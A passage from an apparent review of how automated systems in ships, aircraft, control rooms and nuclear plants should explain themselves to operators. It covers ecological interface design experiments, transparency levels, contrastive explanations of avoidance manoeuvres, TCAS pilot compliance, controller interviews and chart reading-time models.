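- Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious control, such as holding a vessel steady against the wind with a joystick.
- Rule-based behaviour links a familiar cue to a learned action, as when a certain alarm makes an operator close a certain valve.
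- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the machine works, which people need when no rule fits.

Skills and rules depend on perception, which is quick and takes little effort. Reasoning is slow, proceeds one step at a time and is soon limited by working memory. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people solve a size problem either by eye or by arithmetic. More of the people using arithmetic got exactly the right answer, but their answers varied over ten times as much as those judged by eye. An operator would usually prefer a method that is roughly right every time to one that is exactly right more often but sometimes far off.

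People also fall back on perception when the display isn't suited to it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling circuit from the level in one vessel, the pressuriser. This worked in normal conditions, but the level became unreliable once water in the circuit began to boil. The operators kept using it and concluded that there was plenty of water. Vicente and Rasmussen propose a display that would have let the operators see directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions.

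They derive one design principle for each level of behaviour. For skills, operators should be able to act directly on objects in the display, and small visual elements should combine into larger ones, just as small movements combine into practised routines. For rules, each cue should correspond consistently to one of the relationships that govern the process. The pressuriser level did not. For knowledge, the display should show the abstraction hierarchy, so operators can reason from it without keeping the whole plant in mind.

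Because people prefer to rely on perception, they may overlook whatever a short display leaves out. In one experiment that Vicente and Rasmussen describe, people who saw a diagram of possible faults with some branches missing tended to overlook the missing faults, and so did technical experts. In another, people given an incomplete decision diagram did worse than people given none. A display of four attribution bars has this problem, but so does a chart, where an officer may well take a blank patch for open water.

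Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge other limits. Designers can only display relationships they understand, some important quantities have no sensor, and noisy readings make a healthy plant appear to break its rules slightly. They also left open whether the method would work outside industrial processes. After 25 years of attempts in other fields, *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reported several usability concerns.

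### The DURESS experiments

The first test used DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated process that heats and moves water. In the experiment for Vicente's doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991), people used two displays. The physical display showed the component settings and the variables the operator had to keep on target. The ecological display showed these and the functional variables from the higher levels of the hierarchy.

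The participants were experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow or novices. They watched the process for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final value of each variable and diagnosed what had happened. The process worked normally in some trials and had a single fault in others, and in the rest the variables changed in ways that broke the laws of physics. Participants had one session to get used to each display. They received no training in diagnosis and no feedback, because Vicente wanted them to reason about unfamiliar events rather than rely on cues learned through practice.

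The ecological display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the experts. Across participants, accurate diagnosis correlated with good memory for the functional variables but not significantly with memory for the physical ones. The physically impossible trials helped rule out the possibility that the new graphics were just easier to remember. The graphics looked the same in those trials, but people remembered the values significantly less well than when the process made sense.

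The viewing time is close to the time available to some real operators, although nobody in this experiment had to intervene. The advantage for experts is a more serious limit. Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995), in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, also found some evidence that people need theoretical knowledge to get the full benefit. In a second experiment, they found that people who diagnosed faults well with the ecological display tended to start at its most abstract level and work down, as the theory predicts. But among people's background characteristics, previous experience with DURESS predicted performance most reliably.

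*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a later six-month study of people who had time to practise. They ran an interactive version, DURESS II, with either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the process, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Overall, those with the ecological display detected faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them faster, though individuals differed substantially. At the end, each group switched to the other's display.

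DURESS is tiny compared with a power station. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) moved the comparison to a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor and tested six crews licensed to run the real plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six people who operated it.

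Each crew used three sets of displays. One reproduced the plant's old wall panels on computer screens, and another added small trend graphs and other graphics to those plant diagrams. The third was ecological. Plant procedures could resolve the trouble in only three of the six scenarios. An expert awarded points for each correct step, scoring the periods before and after the first alarm separately.

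Lau and colleagues expected the ecological displays to do better in all conditions. The displays had a marked advantage only while operators were monitoring for events that the procedures did not cover, before any alarm had sounded. In the other conditions there was no difference. This benefit is narrower than the theory predicts, and the evidence for it comes from six people. But a takeover also requires noticing that something is wrong before an alarm sounds.

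### Three levels of transparency in one encounter

Vicente and Rasmussen's displays show the state of a process. An officer who supervises an automatic navigator also needs to know its plan. In 2014, Chen and colleagues introduced the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which lists what robots and planning software should disclose to the people working with them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection.

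Level 1 covers the automation's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. All three levels count as transparency in the model, although level 2 is explainability as the term is used here.

In a hypothetical encounter at sea, an automated ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another vessel, about 3 nautical miles away off the starboard bow, is heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course, they will pass 0.1 nautical miles apart, or less than 200 metres. The automated ship proposes to turn 40 degrees to starboard.

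| SAT level | What the display shows | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: state and plan | The other vessel's position, course and speed, and the proposed turn drawn on the chart | Whether the other vessel is really there, and whether the water to starboard is clear |
| 2: reasoning | The vessels are crossing, and the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear | Whether the system has recognised the right kind of encounter |
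| 3: projection | The ships will be closest in about 8 minutes, 1.1 nautical miles apart, if the other vessel keeps its course and speed | Whether that distance is enough, and whether the assumption is reasonable |

Levels 1 and 3 contain most of what the officer needs to accept or reject the turn. Level 2 would help the officer catch a different error. If the system mistook the crossing for a head-on meeting, it would still turn to starboard, because the rules require that in both cases, and the plan on the chart would look right. But it would also predict a turn by the other ship, which the rules require in a head-on meeting but not in this crossing. An officer who saw the words "head-on" would know to watch the next few minutes carefully.

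Proposals for autonomous ships already include much of this. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recommends charts that show the distance at closest approach and the time until then, and displays that trace which collision rule applies.

Experiments with the SAT levels have mostly used simulated military tasks. In one, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included its predictions as well as its plan and reasons. They also predicted its next state better and did not report more workload. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further.

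In two other experiments, college students chose between plans that software had proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles, and some of the software's recommendations were wrong. The students performed best when the display covered all three levels. In the first experiment, students with this display were also best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and they took no longer to respond. The second experiment repeated the first but separated uncertainty from the other predictions and changed the layout, and students with the full display took significantly longer to respond.

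Experiments on convoy routes give the clearest warning about level 2. Software recommended route changes with no reason, with a reason such as dense fog ahead, or with the reason and the age of the report. When people knew little about the alternative route, the reason made them less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit, perhaps because people weren't sure how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. When people had information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped overall, and seemed to worsen performance among those who described themselves as prone to complacency.

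This suggests that a reason is worth showing to an officer when it gives information that the chart doesn't. If the officer can already see both the plan and the alternative, a reason may only make a poor plan more persuasive.

### Comparing the plan with one alternative

A displayed plan shows that the system has chosen to turn to starboard, but an officer who would have turned to port or kept going can't see why it rejected those options. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, address this by adding a contrastive explanation beside the plan. Their screen also shows the original route, the other vessels and their predicted movements, in a layout inspired by displays that another group had tested with 34 navigators.

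Their method suits a planner that chooses between routes by adding up costs:

total cost of a route = sum of its separate costs

or, in symbols, φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), where S is the situation, τ is a route and each f is one cost. The planner tries different combinations of course and speed, predicts where each would take the ship, and chooses the route with the lowest total. It follows that route for five seconds and then calculates again.

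The planner uses seven costs. One is the risk of collision with other vessels, and two concern the international collision rules. Two more penalise departures from the autopilot's intended speed and course, and the last two penalise changes from the previous speed and course. Unlike the weights inside a neural network, each cost has a meaning a navigator can recognise, so the explanation can use the planner's own figures without a surrogate model.

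The program compares the proposed route with the original route, which takes no avoiding action, and with an alternative that has a feature a navigator might have preferred: a turn to port, a turn to starboard, a lower speed, or a path closer to or farther from the original. Many routes may share that feature, so the program uses the best-scoring one. This makes the comparison fairer, since almost any plan looks good beside a badly chosen alternative. In the study, the researchers chose the feature for each encounter.

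For each comparison, the program finds the costs on which the proposed route does better and keeps only the one with the largest difference:

chosen cost = the f with the largest value of f(S, alternative) − f(S, proposed route)

Here is the calculation for the invented crossing, with made-up costs. The three costs that the table omits are zero for every route.

| Cost | Proposed: 40° to starboard | Original course | Alternative: 40° to port |
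|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 4 | 60 | 7 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Departure from the intended course | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Change from the previous course | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 80 | 44 |

Compared with the original course, the proposed turn lowers the collision-risk score by 56 (from 60 to 4) and the rules score by 20, so the program chooses collision risk. Compared with the turn to port, it lowers the collision-risk score by only 3 but the rules score by 25, so the program chooses the rules.

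An officer could not interpret a saving of 56, so the last step translates each chosen cost into a measure that navigators use. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, the cost of breaking the rules becomes the rule number, and the cost of leaving the intended course becomes the change of course. In this example, the officer would learn that with the proposed turn the ship passes 1.1 nautical miles from the other vessel instead of 0.1. The second comparison would cite Rule 15, under which a ship in this position should avoid crossing ahead of the other. If the ship turned to port, it would cross ahead at a distance of 0.9 nautical miles.

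Both statements are short, use terms the officer already uses, and answer questions the officer might ask. They are also one-sided by design. The program includes only the criteria on which its own plan does better, so its statements leave out that the original course would avoid a detour. An officer who wants to know the plan's disadvantages has to work them out from the chart.

The statements also depend on what the planner has detected and how its designers weighted its criteria. If the other vessel is not where the system has placed it, the comparison may be convincing but wrong. The position on the chart remains the officer's best check, which is a good reason to show the contrast alongside the displayed plan rather than in place of it.

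Jose and colleagues also try to give the explanation early. The program simulates the coming encounter in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's settings, or until the predictions become too unreliable. It then shows the comparison before that moment arrives. This gives the officer more time to read, but only as much as the program can reliably predict the other vessels' movements ahead of time.

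### Four officers, sixteen decisions

Four experienced mariners, all current or former holders of senior deck officer certificates, tried the system. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, each watched four videos of simulated traffic on a ferry route in calm weather and decided whether to accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre. The ship was a fast, agile boat 8 metres long. The system had the exact positions of the other vessels, which kept to straight courses and never gave way.

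| Encounter | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Trials 1 and 2: one other vessel, meeting head-on in one trial and crossing in the other | All four officers accepted both manoeuvres |
| Trial 3: two vessels, both meeting head-on | Three declined, one accepted |
| Trial 4: two crossing vessels, one with right of way and one without | Three accepted, one declined |

The three officers who declined the manoeuvre in trial 3 wanted to contact the other vessels and take a different route that broke a collision rule. Mariners can agree on such things by radio, but none of the planner's seven costs covers agreements between ships, so comparing those costs could not have answered the officers' objection. The explanation may still have helped them see that the system was following the rule strictly, and one participant said that the alternative made it easier to decide to accept the manoeuvre in that trial.

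Afterwards, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. They rated the explanations favourably for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare with the plan. Their overall preference was also positive. They were less sure that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues suggest this was partly because the screen lacked the standard electronic chart, the radar plotting aid and a camera view.

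Jose and colleagues asked the officers one question about how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly, and concluded from the answers that the explanations added to workload, probably because there was more to process. They used neither a workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX nor a secondary task, so they inferred this from opinions about speed. The officers' comments suggest that the effect depends on the traffic. One paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the path on the chart was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

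These results do not show how fast an officer can use the explanation. The researchers reminded participants that the situations were urgent, but let them pause, play and rewind the videos freely. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the sixteen decisions would have been different with the chart alone. Jose and colleagues add that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty.

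The officers' suggestions are probably the most useful result for a designer. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves, which would make the comparison more relevant but take time in an urgent encounter. One saw little point in alternatives that reduced speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Another expected the comparisons to be more useful on large ships, which respond slowly and leave less room to correct a bad choice. The officers disagreed about when an explanation should appear, and Jose and colleagues propose letting them call it up when they want it.

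## Third view: instruct the operator now and explain at another time

Designers who take the third view would keep explanations out of the decisive moment. They argue that an explanation helps only an operator who has time to weigh it and can still choose differently. When only a few seconds remain, reading it delays the response, and the operator has no time to settle any doubts it raises. They would therefore give the operator a short instruction in the moment and explain the reasons in training, in an earlier warning, on a screen the operator can open during quiet periods, or in a review afterwards.

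The main example is TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Pilots have used it for decades, and radar recordings show how well they follow it.

### Two words and a green arc

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and height. According to *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the system times its alerts mainly by how long is left until the two aircraft are closest. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them how to avoid it.

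| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet | 25 s before closest approach | 15 s before | 10 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s | 15 s |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s | 13 s |

Two airliners approaching each other at a combined 900 knots get a quarter of a nautical mile closer every second. At 30,000 feet, their crews would get the traffic advisory when the planes were 12 nautical miles apart, and the resolution advisory at 8.75.

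The resolution advisory begins with a spoken instruction such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". At the same time, coloured arcs appear on the vertical speed indicator, which shows how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending. A green arc marks the vertical speeds to fly and red arcs mark those to avoid, so the pilot only has to bring the needle out of the red and into the green. If the pilot responds too slowly or the other aircraft changes its path, the instruction may become stronger or reverse. The advisory ends with the announcement "Clear of conflict". The crew does not learn at any point during the advisory why the system chose a climb over a descent.

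The cockpit also has a traffic display, which is close to what supporters of the second view would offer. The FAA advises pilots not to manoeuvre based on it alone, because the directions it shows are inaccurate. An aircraft converging at a right angle can appear to converge at 45 degrees.

Pilots have another reason not to work out their own solution. When both aircraft carry the system, the first to identify the threat chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other takes the opposite one. A pilot who ignores the instruction may therefore meet the other aircraft going the same way. In 2002 a cargo plane and a charter plane collided over Europe, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015). The cargo crew descended as TCAS directed. The charter crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Under the FAA's guidance, an advisory takes precedence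 over a controller's instruction.

The FAA asks pilots for an "instinctive, immediate reaction" to an advisory, with two exceptions. They may decline if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. In rare cases the system issues an advisory when there is no threat, and the crew may not have time to check. They are to report anything suspicious after the flight, so that somebody can look for a fault.

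### What pilots learn beforehand

Training can explain how the system behaves in all encounters, though it can't explain a particular one in advance. *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists things crews should know, including that the traffic display shows directions inaccurately, that the system does not track aircraft climbing or descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and that warnings about the ground or wind shear take priority over it.

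Crews also learn when the system withholds instructions. It gives no "Descend" below 1,100 feet above the ground and no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. A pilot who knows this won't waste time at 900 feet wondering why no resolution advisory followed a traffic advisory.

This knowledge depends on the quality of the training. The *TCAS RA Survey*, which asked pilots about advisories, found that training covers the less common ones, such as a crossing climb, only around 30% of the time. In a crossing climb, the pilot climbs through the other aircraft's height to get clear of it. The reason for this instruction is probably the hardest to guess in the moment, so it needs the most explanation beforehand.

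An instruction given without a reason must also be unambiguous. Older versions of the system told pilots to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), a briefing from the body that coordinates European air traffic, reports many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead, and says that only chance prevented accidents. The current version replaces the phrase with "Level off, level off".

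### How often pilots follow the instruction

A EUROCONTROL study reported by Fortune in 2015 found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, and 36% failed to do so when a further instruction followed. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) give the most detailed figures in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and judged most of them in two ways.

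The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. The more lenient one allows five seconds for the pilot to react, then a steady acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. It also allows an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data:

speed a pilot should have reached = speed at the advisory − (3 × 483) + 300

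This version of the formula is for a climbing aircraft told to level off. If the aircraft is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute, a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed will still be climbing at about 950 feet per minute after eight seconds. Under the strict method, this counts as going the wrong way. Under the lenient method, any climb rate up to about 1,250 feet per minute counts as following the advisory.

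| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The lenient method probably gives a more accurate count of wrong directions, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method overcounts them. By the lenient method, 86% of aircraft were at least moving as instructed. But by either method, pilots correctly followed "Climb" and "Descend" advisories in no more than about a third of cases. Of the 38 aircraft in level flight when one of these advisories came, only 2 followed it.

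Pilots failed to follow many advisories at high altitude as well as low, so seeing the other aircraft, the reason often given for the low-altitude cases, can't be the whole explanation. The study did not investigate pilots' reasons. In its close encounters with a "Descend" advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically if the pilot followed the advisory, 295 feet if the response was too weak, and 60 feet if the pilot went the wrong way. These averages come from only four, twelve and two cases, respectively.

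A two-word instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a correct response, but the little evidence there is suggests that a reason on the screen wouldn't have helped. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, whereas a training programme was effective. Michalski and Drozdowski recommend that airlines monitor how crews respond and give them feedback, which moves part of the explanation to after the flight.

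### When controllers want a reason

Air traffic controllers usually have longer to decide than pilots. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries what they would want from an AI system that proposes ways to keep aircraft apart. The controllers had 7.8 years of experience on average, and three were instructors. In video sessions of two to three and a half hours, they imagined working a busy sector when the system detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. For each of 11 purposes, they said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

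| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| Finding out why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Settling a disagreement with the system | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Confirming advice they already agreed with | None, and 1 on request |

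Controllers most wanted explanations for work away from live traffic. Two said that explanations for learning or for comparing similar conflicts mattered more afterwards. Several said that reading a reason takes time, and one said they would not need it after rejecting the advice. Controllers who distrusted the system expected to distrust its explanations too.

Another controller thought an explanation could completely change their decision, especially if the system had detected something they had missed. For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button, explanations they could switch off, and a few keywords instead of full sentences. For reviews, they wanted pictures of the traffic and radar playback.

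These preferences support moving most, but not all, of the explanation to another time. When the controllers ranked the 11 purposes by importance, they put making sure the advice was safe first and reports and conversations with supervisors last. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people. The controllers were also describing an imaginary system in an unhurried conversation. A different kind of study is needed to find out what they would read with two aircraft converging, and whether it would help.

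### Matching detail to the time available

The designer of a "Why?" button has to decide how much explanation it should give. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theory from psychology for this purpose. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events in terms of general features and goals, and about near ones in terms of concrete details. An event can be distant in time, in space, socially, or because it seems unlikely.

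McDermott and Folds had already used the theory to arrange information for military commanders in six levels. The top level contains the main result and takes about 10 seconds to absorb. The second adds the main causes and takes about 30 seconds. Each further level includes everything above it and adds more evidence. The sixth includes all the data and the alternatives considered, and takes over an hour.

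Venditti and colleagues reduced this to four levels for an assistant that proposes the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante airport in Spain. They first studied the controllers' tasks and the information each decision needed, then set a reading time for each level and removed levels that controllers found unnecessary.

| Level | What the controller can see | When | Time allowed to absorb it |
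|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during work | Under 5 s |
| 2 | The proposed order, and a short reason for a change | During work | Under 10 s |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work, on request | Under 1 min |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 min |

The controller can hover over an aircraft's number to get level 2 in a busy period, or click on it to get level 3 in a quieter period. Supervisors and trainers can use the log. The system calculates the order that finishes all the landings and take-offs soonest, so the short explanation shows when an aircraft is expected to use the runway. If two aircraft swap places, it also shows which one is now first.

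That is quick to read, but it hardly gives a reason. It doesn't show whether the order changed because an arriving aircraft slowed down or because another started its engines. A controller who needs to know has to open level 3, which may take up to a minute. The time limits are targets set by the designers, who described the assistant after only early sessions with simple prototypes.

The psychological theory also fits the interface less well than the table suggests. If people think concretely about what is near, a controller dealing with an aircraft on final approach should be thinking about details, but that is when the interface shows the fewest. The theory offers a sensible way to arrange explanations from summary to detail. Reading time is the reason to show the summary when time is short, and it is a good enough reason without the theory.

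### Letting the system choose the detail

An overloaded operator may not have a hand free to ask for more or less explanation. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would make the adjustment automatically. A model would estimate the operator's workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, then use those estimates to infer the operator's trust in the machine. The system would change the timing, length and form of its explanations accordingly. The proposal is a framework, mainly for emergency response, and is not yet a working system.

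Its rules are reasonable individually but can conflict. High workload calls for a short summary, and high stress for an early, calming explanation. When the machine is hard to predict, the operator should get the reasons for its actions. But an operator in trouble is likely to be overloaded by a machine that is behaving unpredictably, so one rule calls for a shorter explanation and another for a longer one.

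More worryingly, Fernando and colleagues suggest that when the machine performs badly, it should give corrective or reassuring explanations, along with indicators of confidence, to restore trust. But if the machine is failing, the operator ought to trust it less, and reassurance would encourage over-reliance. It would be safer to try to match the operator's trust to the machine's recent performance.

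Measurement is also a problem. *LLMs in the Loop* (Chandrayan and Alvarez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies of driver monitoring with language models, points out that researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. "Distraction" can mean using a phone, looking away from the road, or steering in a way that suggests poor awareness. The survey also found that large language models are too slow to run reliably on a car's own computers unless developers compress them. An explanation that adapts after the decision has passed doesn't help the driver. Until the measurements improve, a fixed short message with more detail on request is easier to test, and operators can learn what to expect from it.

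### If there is no time to judge

Some designers would go further and remove the operator from the response. When there is too little time for judgement, having an operator carry out an instruction adds delay and a chance of error, so the machine should act safely by itself or warn earlier.

Aviation is moving partly in this direction. Some autopilots can already fly a resolution advisory, and the FAA notes that they may accelerate less sharply than a pilot but start sooner. The pilot watches and takes over if the autopilot doesn't follow the instruction. Airbus presents its version as a way to improve on pilots' poor compliance. In Pritchett and Fleming's results, however, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance in crossing climbs.

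Warning earlier has its own drawback, because predictions get less reliable the further ahead they reach. About 65% of the advisories in Michalski and Drozdowski's data told the pilot to level off. The system typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another is flying at the next level, 1,000 feet away. Many of these pilots were about to level off anyway. An earlier threshold would probably alert more such pilots, and people who get many needless alarms learn to discount them. The FAA prefers to prevent the situation by advising pilots to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet per minute for the last 1,000 feet. Airbus has a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

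The case for automatic action depends on two conditions that TCAS largely meets. First, there must be an action that is safe even if the alarm is false. An unnecessary climb usually just takes the aircraft away from its assigned height for a while, but a docking vessel that stops its thrusters in a strong wind may drift into the quay. Second, the instruction must come from something other than the failing automation. TCAS is separate from both the pilot and air traffic control. A docking network with a wrong speed estimate can't alert the officer to take over, so a ship would need an independent monitor with its own sensors. Where neither condition holds, the officer still has to judge what to do.

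### The operator who has only obeyed

Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate tasks because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people to handle whatever they could not work out how to automate. Operators then face the hardest situations with the least practice. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the process, which people recall easily only if they use it often and learn properly only by acting and seeing the result.

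Bainbridge applied this to instructions. Designers can't foresee every fault, so written procedures will sometimes fail. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a fault. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than they can and takes more into account. At best, they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

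This objection is weaker against TCAS than against the third view in general. A pilot obeys an advisory for perhaps half a minute and uses judgement for the rest of the flight. An officer who spent years supervising automatic dockings and only responding to prompts would have little judgement left. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. The Norwegian rule on docking by hand serves the same purpose.

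Her argument also means that, under the third view, a designer who removes the reasons from the decisive moment has to make sure that operators see them and practise with them at another time. Storing the reasons in a log isn't enough if nobody opens it.

### What European rules require

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which Fennedy and colleagues quote, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". EASA separates the explanations that operators need from those for developers and auditors, and asks designers to consider how urgent the situation is and to let users request more detail. The guidance doesn't specify the timing in seconds, and an instruction with the reasons available later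 could satisfy it if the designer can justify the choice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. Designers must make it possible for people to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
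- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

The article doesn't require an explanation of every decision as it happens, and training could provide much of the understanding operators need. But a display that gives only instructions would make it hard for operators to notice abnormal behaviour and know when to press the stop button.

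Article 14 applies directly to only some of the machines discussed here, such as safety components in the supply of electricity. For aircraft, marine equipment, cars and trains, the Act leaves the requirements to each sector's own legislation, but the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it adds rules on AI to that legislation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article would apply to uses such as electricity supply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so designers of control rooms may want to check the date in the Act's current consolidated text.

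## How long an explanation takes to read

The officer at the quay had 25 seconds to start the thrusters and could spend about 10 of them reading. The designers of the docking bars and the nuclear map did not time anybody reading them, so any estimate of whether either display could be read in that time has to come from studies of people reading other things, such as charts of house prices, one-word cues in a game, control panels and patient monitors. Many of those people had no deadline, so their reading times are hard to apply to a ship's bridge.

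### Counting the pieces of a chart

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to predict reading time from what a chart contains. It counts visual chunks, which are pieces of a chart that the eye takes in as a unit. Designers usually simplify an explanation by cutting the number of features, but Abdul and colleagues argued that this overlooks what the reader sees, because one wavy line may take more effort to read than one bar.

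Their charts explained models that add up a separate effect for each feature. If the effect is curved, the chart shows it as a line graph, and the eye breaks the line wherever it changes direction:

chunks in a curved line = number of turning points + 1

A line that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and therefore three chunks. If the effect is a straight line, the designer can draw either a line graph or a single bar whose length gives the feature's weight. The total is then:

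cognitive load ∝ curved chunks + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

Here α and β are the weights of a straight-line graph and a bar relative to one curved chunk. To estimate such weights, Abdul and colleagues recruited people online and showed them charts explaining a model of Boston house prices. Of the 1,318 people who started, 305 passed the screening, which included a chart-reading test. Each saw one of 27 variants, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of lines and bars. Participants were told to memorise the chart because it would disappear before the questions. Reading time ended when they clicked to continue.

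The fitted equation was:

log(reading time) = 0.385 × curved graphs − 0.073 × chunks in those graphs + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.049 × bars + other terms

The other terms are a constant, the reader's age, and how accurately the reader recalled the chart. A bar added about two thirds as much as a straight-line graph did. A curved graph with a typical number of chunks, about 3.4, added 0.385 − 0.073 × 3.4 = 0.137, or nearly as much as three bars.

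The minus sign means that, for a given number of graphs, more chunks went with slightly shorter reading times, whereas the theory predicts longer ones. The number of chunks per graph hardly varied in this study, so it could not separate the effects of chunks and graphs well. The estimates of how much time bars and graphs add are easier to believe than the estimate for a turning point.

### Four bars against twelve

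For a chart made only of bars, going from four bars to twelve adds 8 × 0.049 = 0.392 to the logarithm of the reading time. The effect in seconds depends on the base of the logarithm, which Abdul and colleagues do not state.

| Base | One extra bar | Twelve bars compared with four | If four bars took 10 s (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithm (e) | 5% longer | 1.5 times as long | 15 s |
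| Base 10 | 12% longer | 2.5 times as long | 25 s |

Statisticians usually use the natural logarithm, so 1.5 is probably the right figure. With either logarithm, the time less than tripled when the number of bars tripled. The published equation omits the value of the constant, so it gives the ratios between times but not the times themselves.

The same calculation can't be relied on for the docking network's 40 attributions, because the study never went above 12 features. It would make 40 bars take 5.8 times as long to read as four with natural logarithms, and 58 times as long with base 10. The study's readers were also memorising the chart at their own pace, whereas an officer only needs to see whether something looks wrong. Even with the readers' age and recall included, the equation explained about a third of the variation in log reading time (R² = 0.34).

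Trained operators might read an explanation faster or more slowly than these readers. An officer who has watched the same four bars for months should read them faster than somebody seeing a chart for the first time. But the house-price charts showed fixed weights, which a person can learn once, while the docking bars change throughout the approach and the officer also has to watch the ship.

Abdul and colleagues then compared three explanations of a model with 12 features. One used only bars, one used line graphs, and the third, COGAM, mixed the two to stay accurate with fewer chunks. 398 people passed the screening, although the three groups add up to 381. People read the bars and COGAM about equally fast, and they read both faster and remembered both better than the line graphs. The groups did not differ significantly in reported effort, perhaps because everyone found the task demanding.

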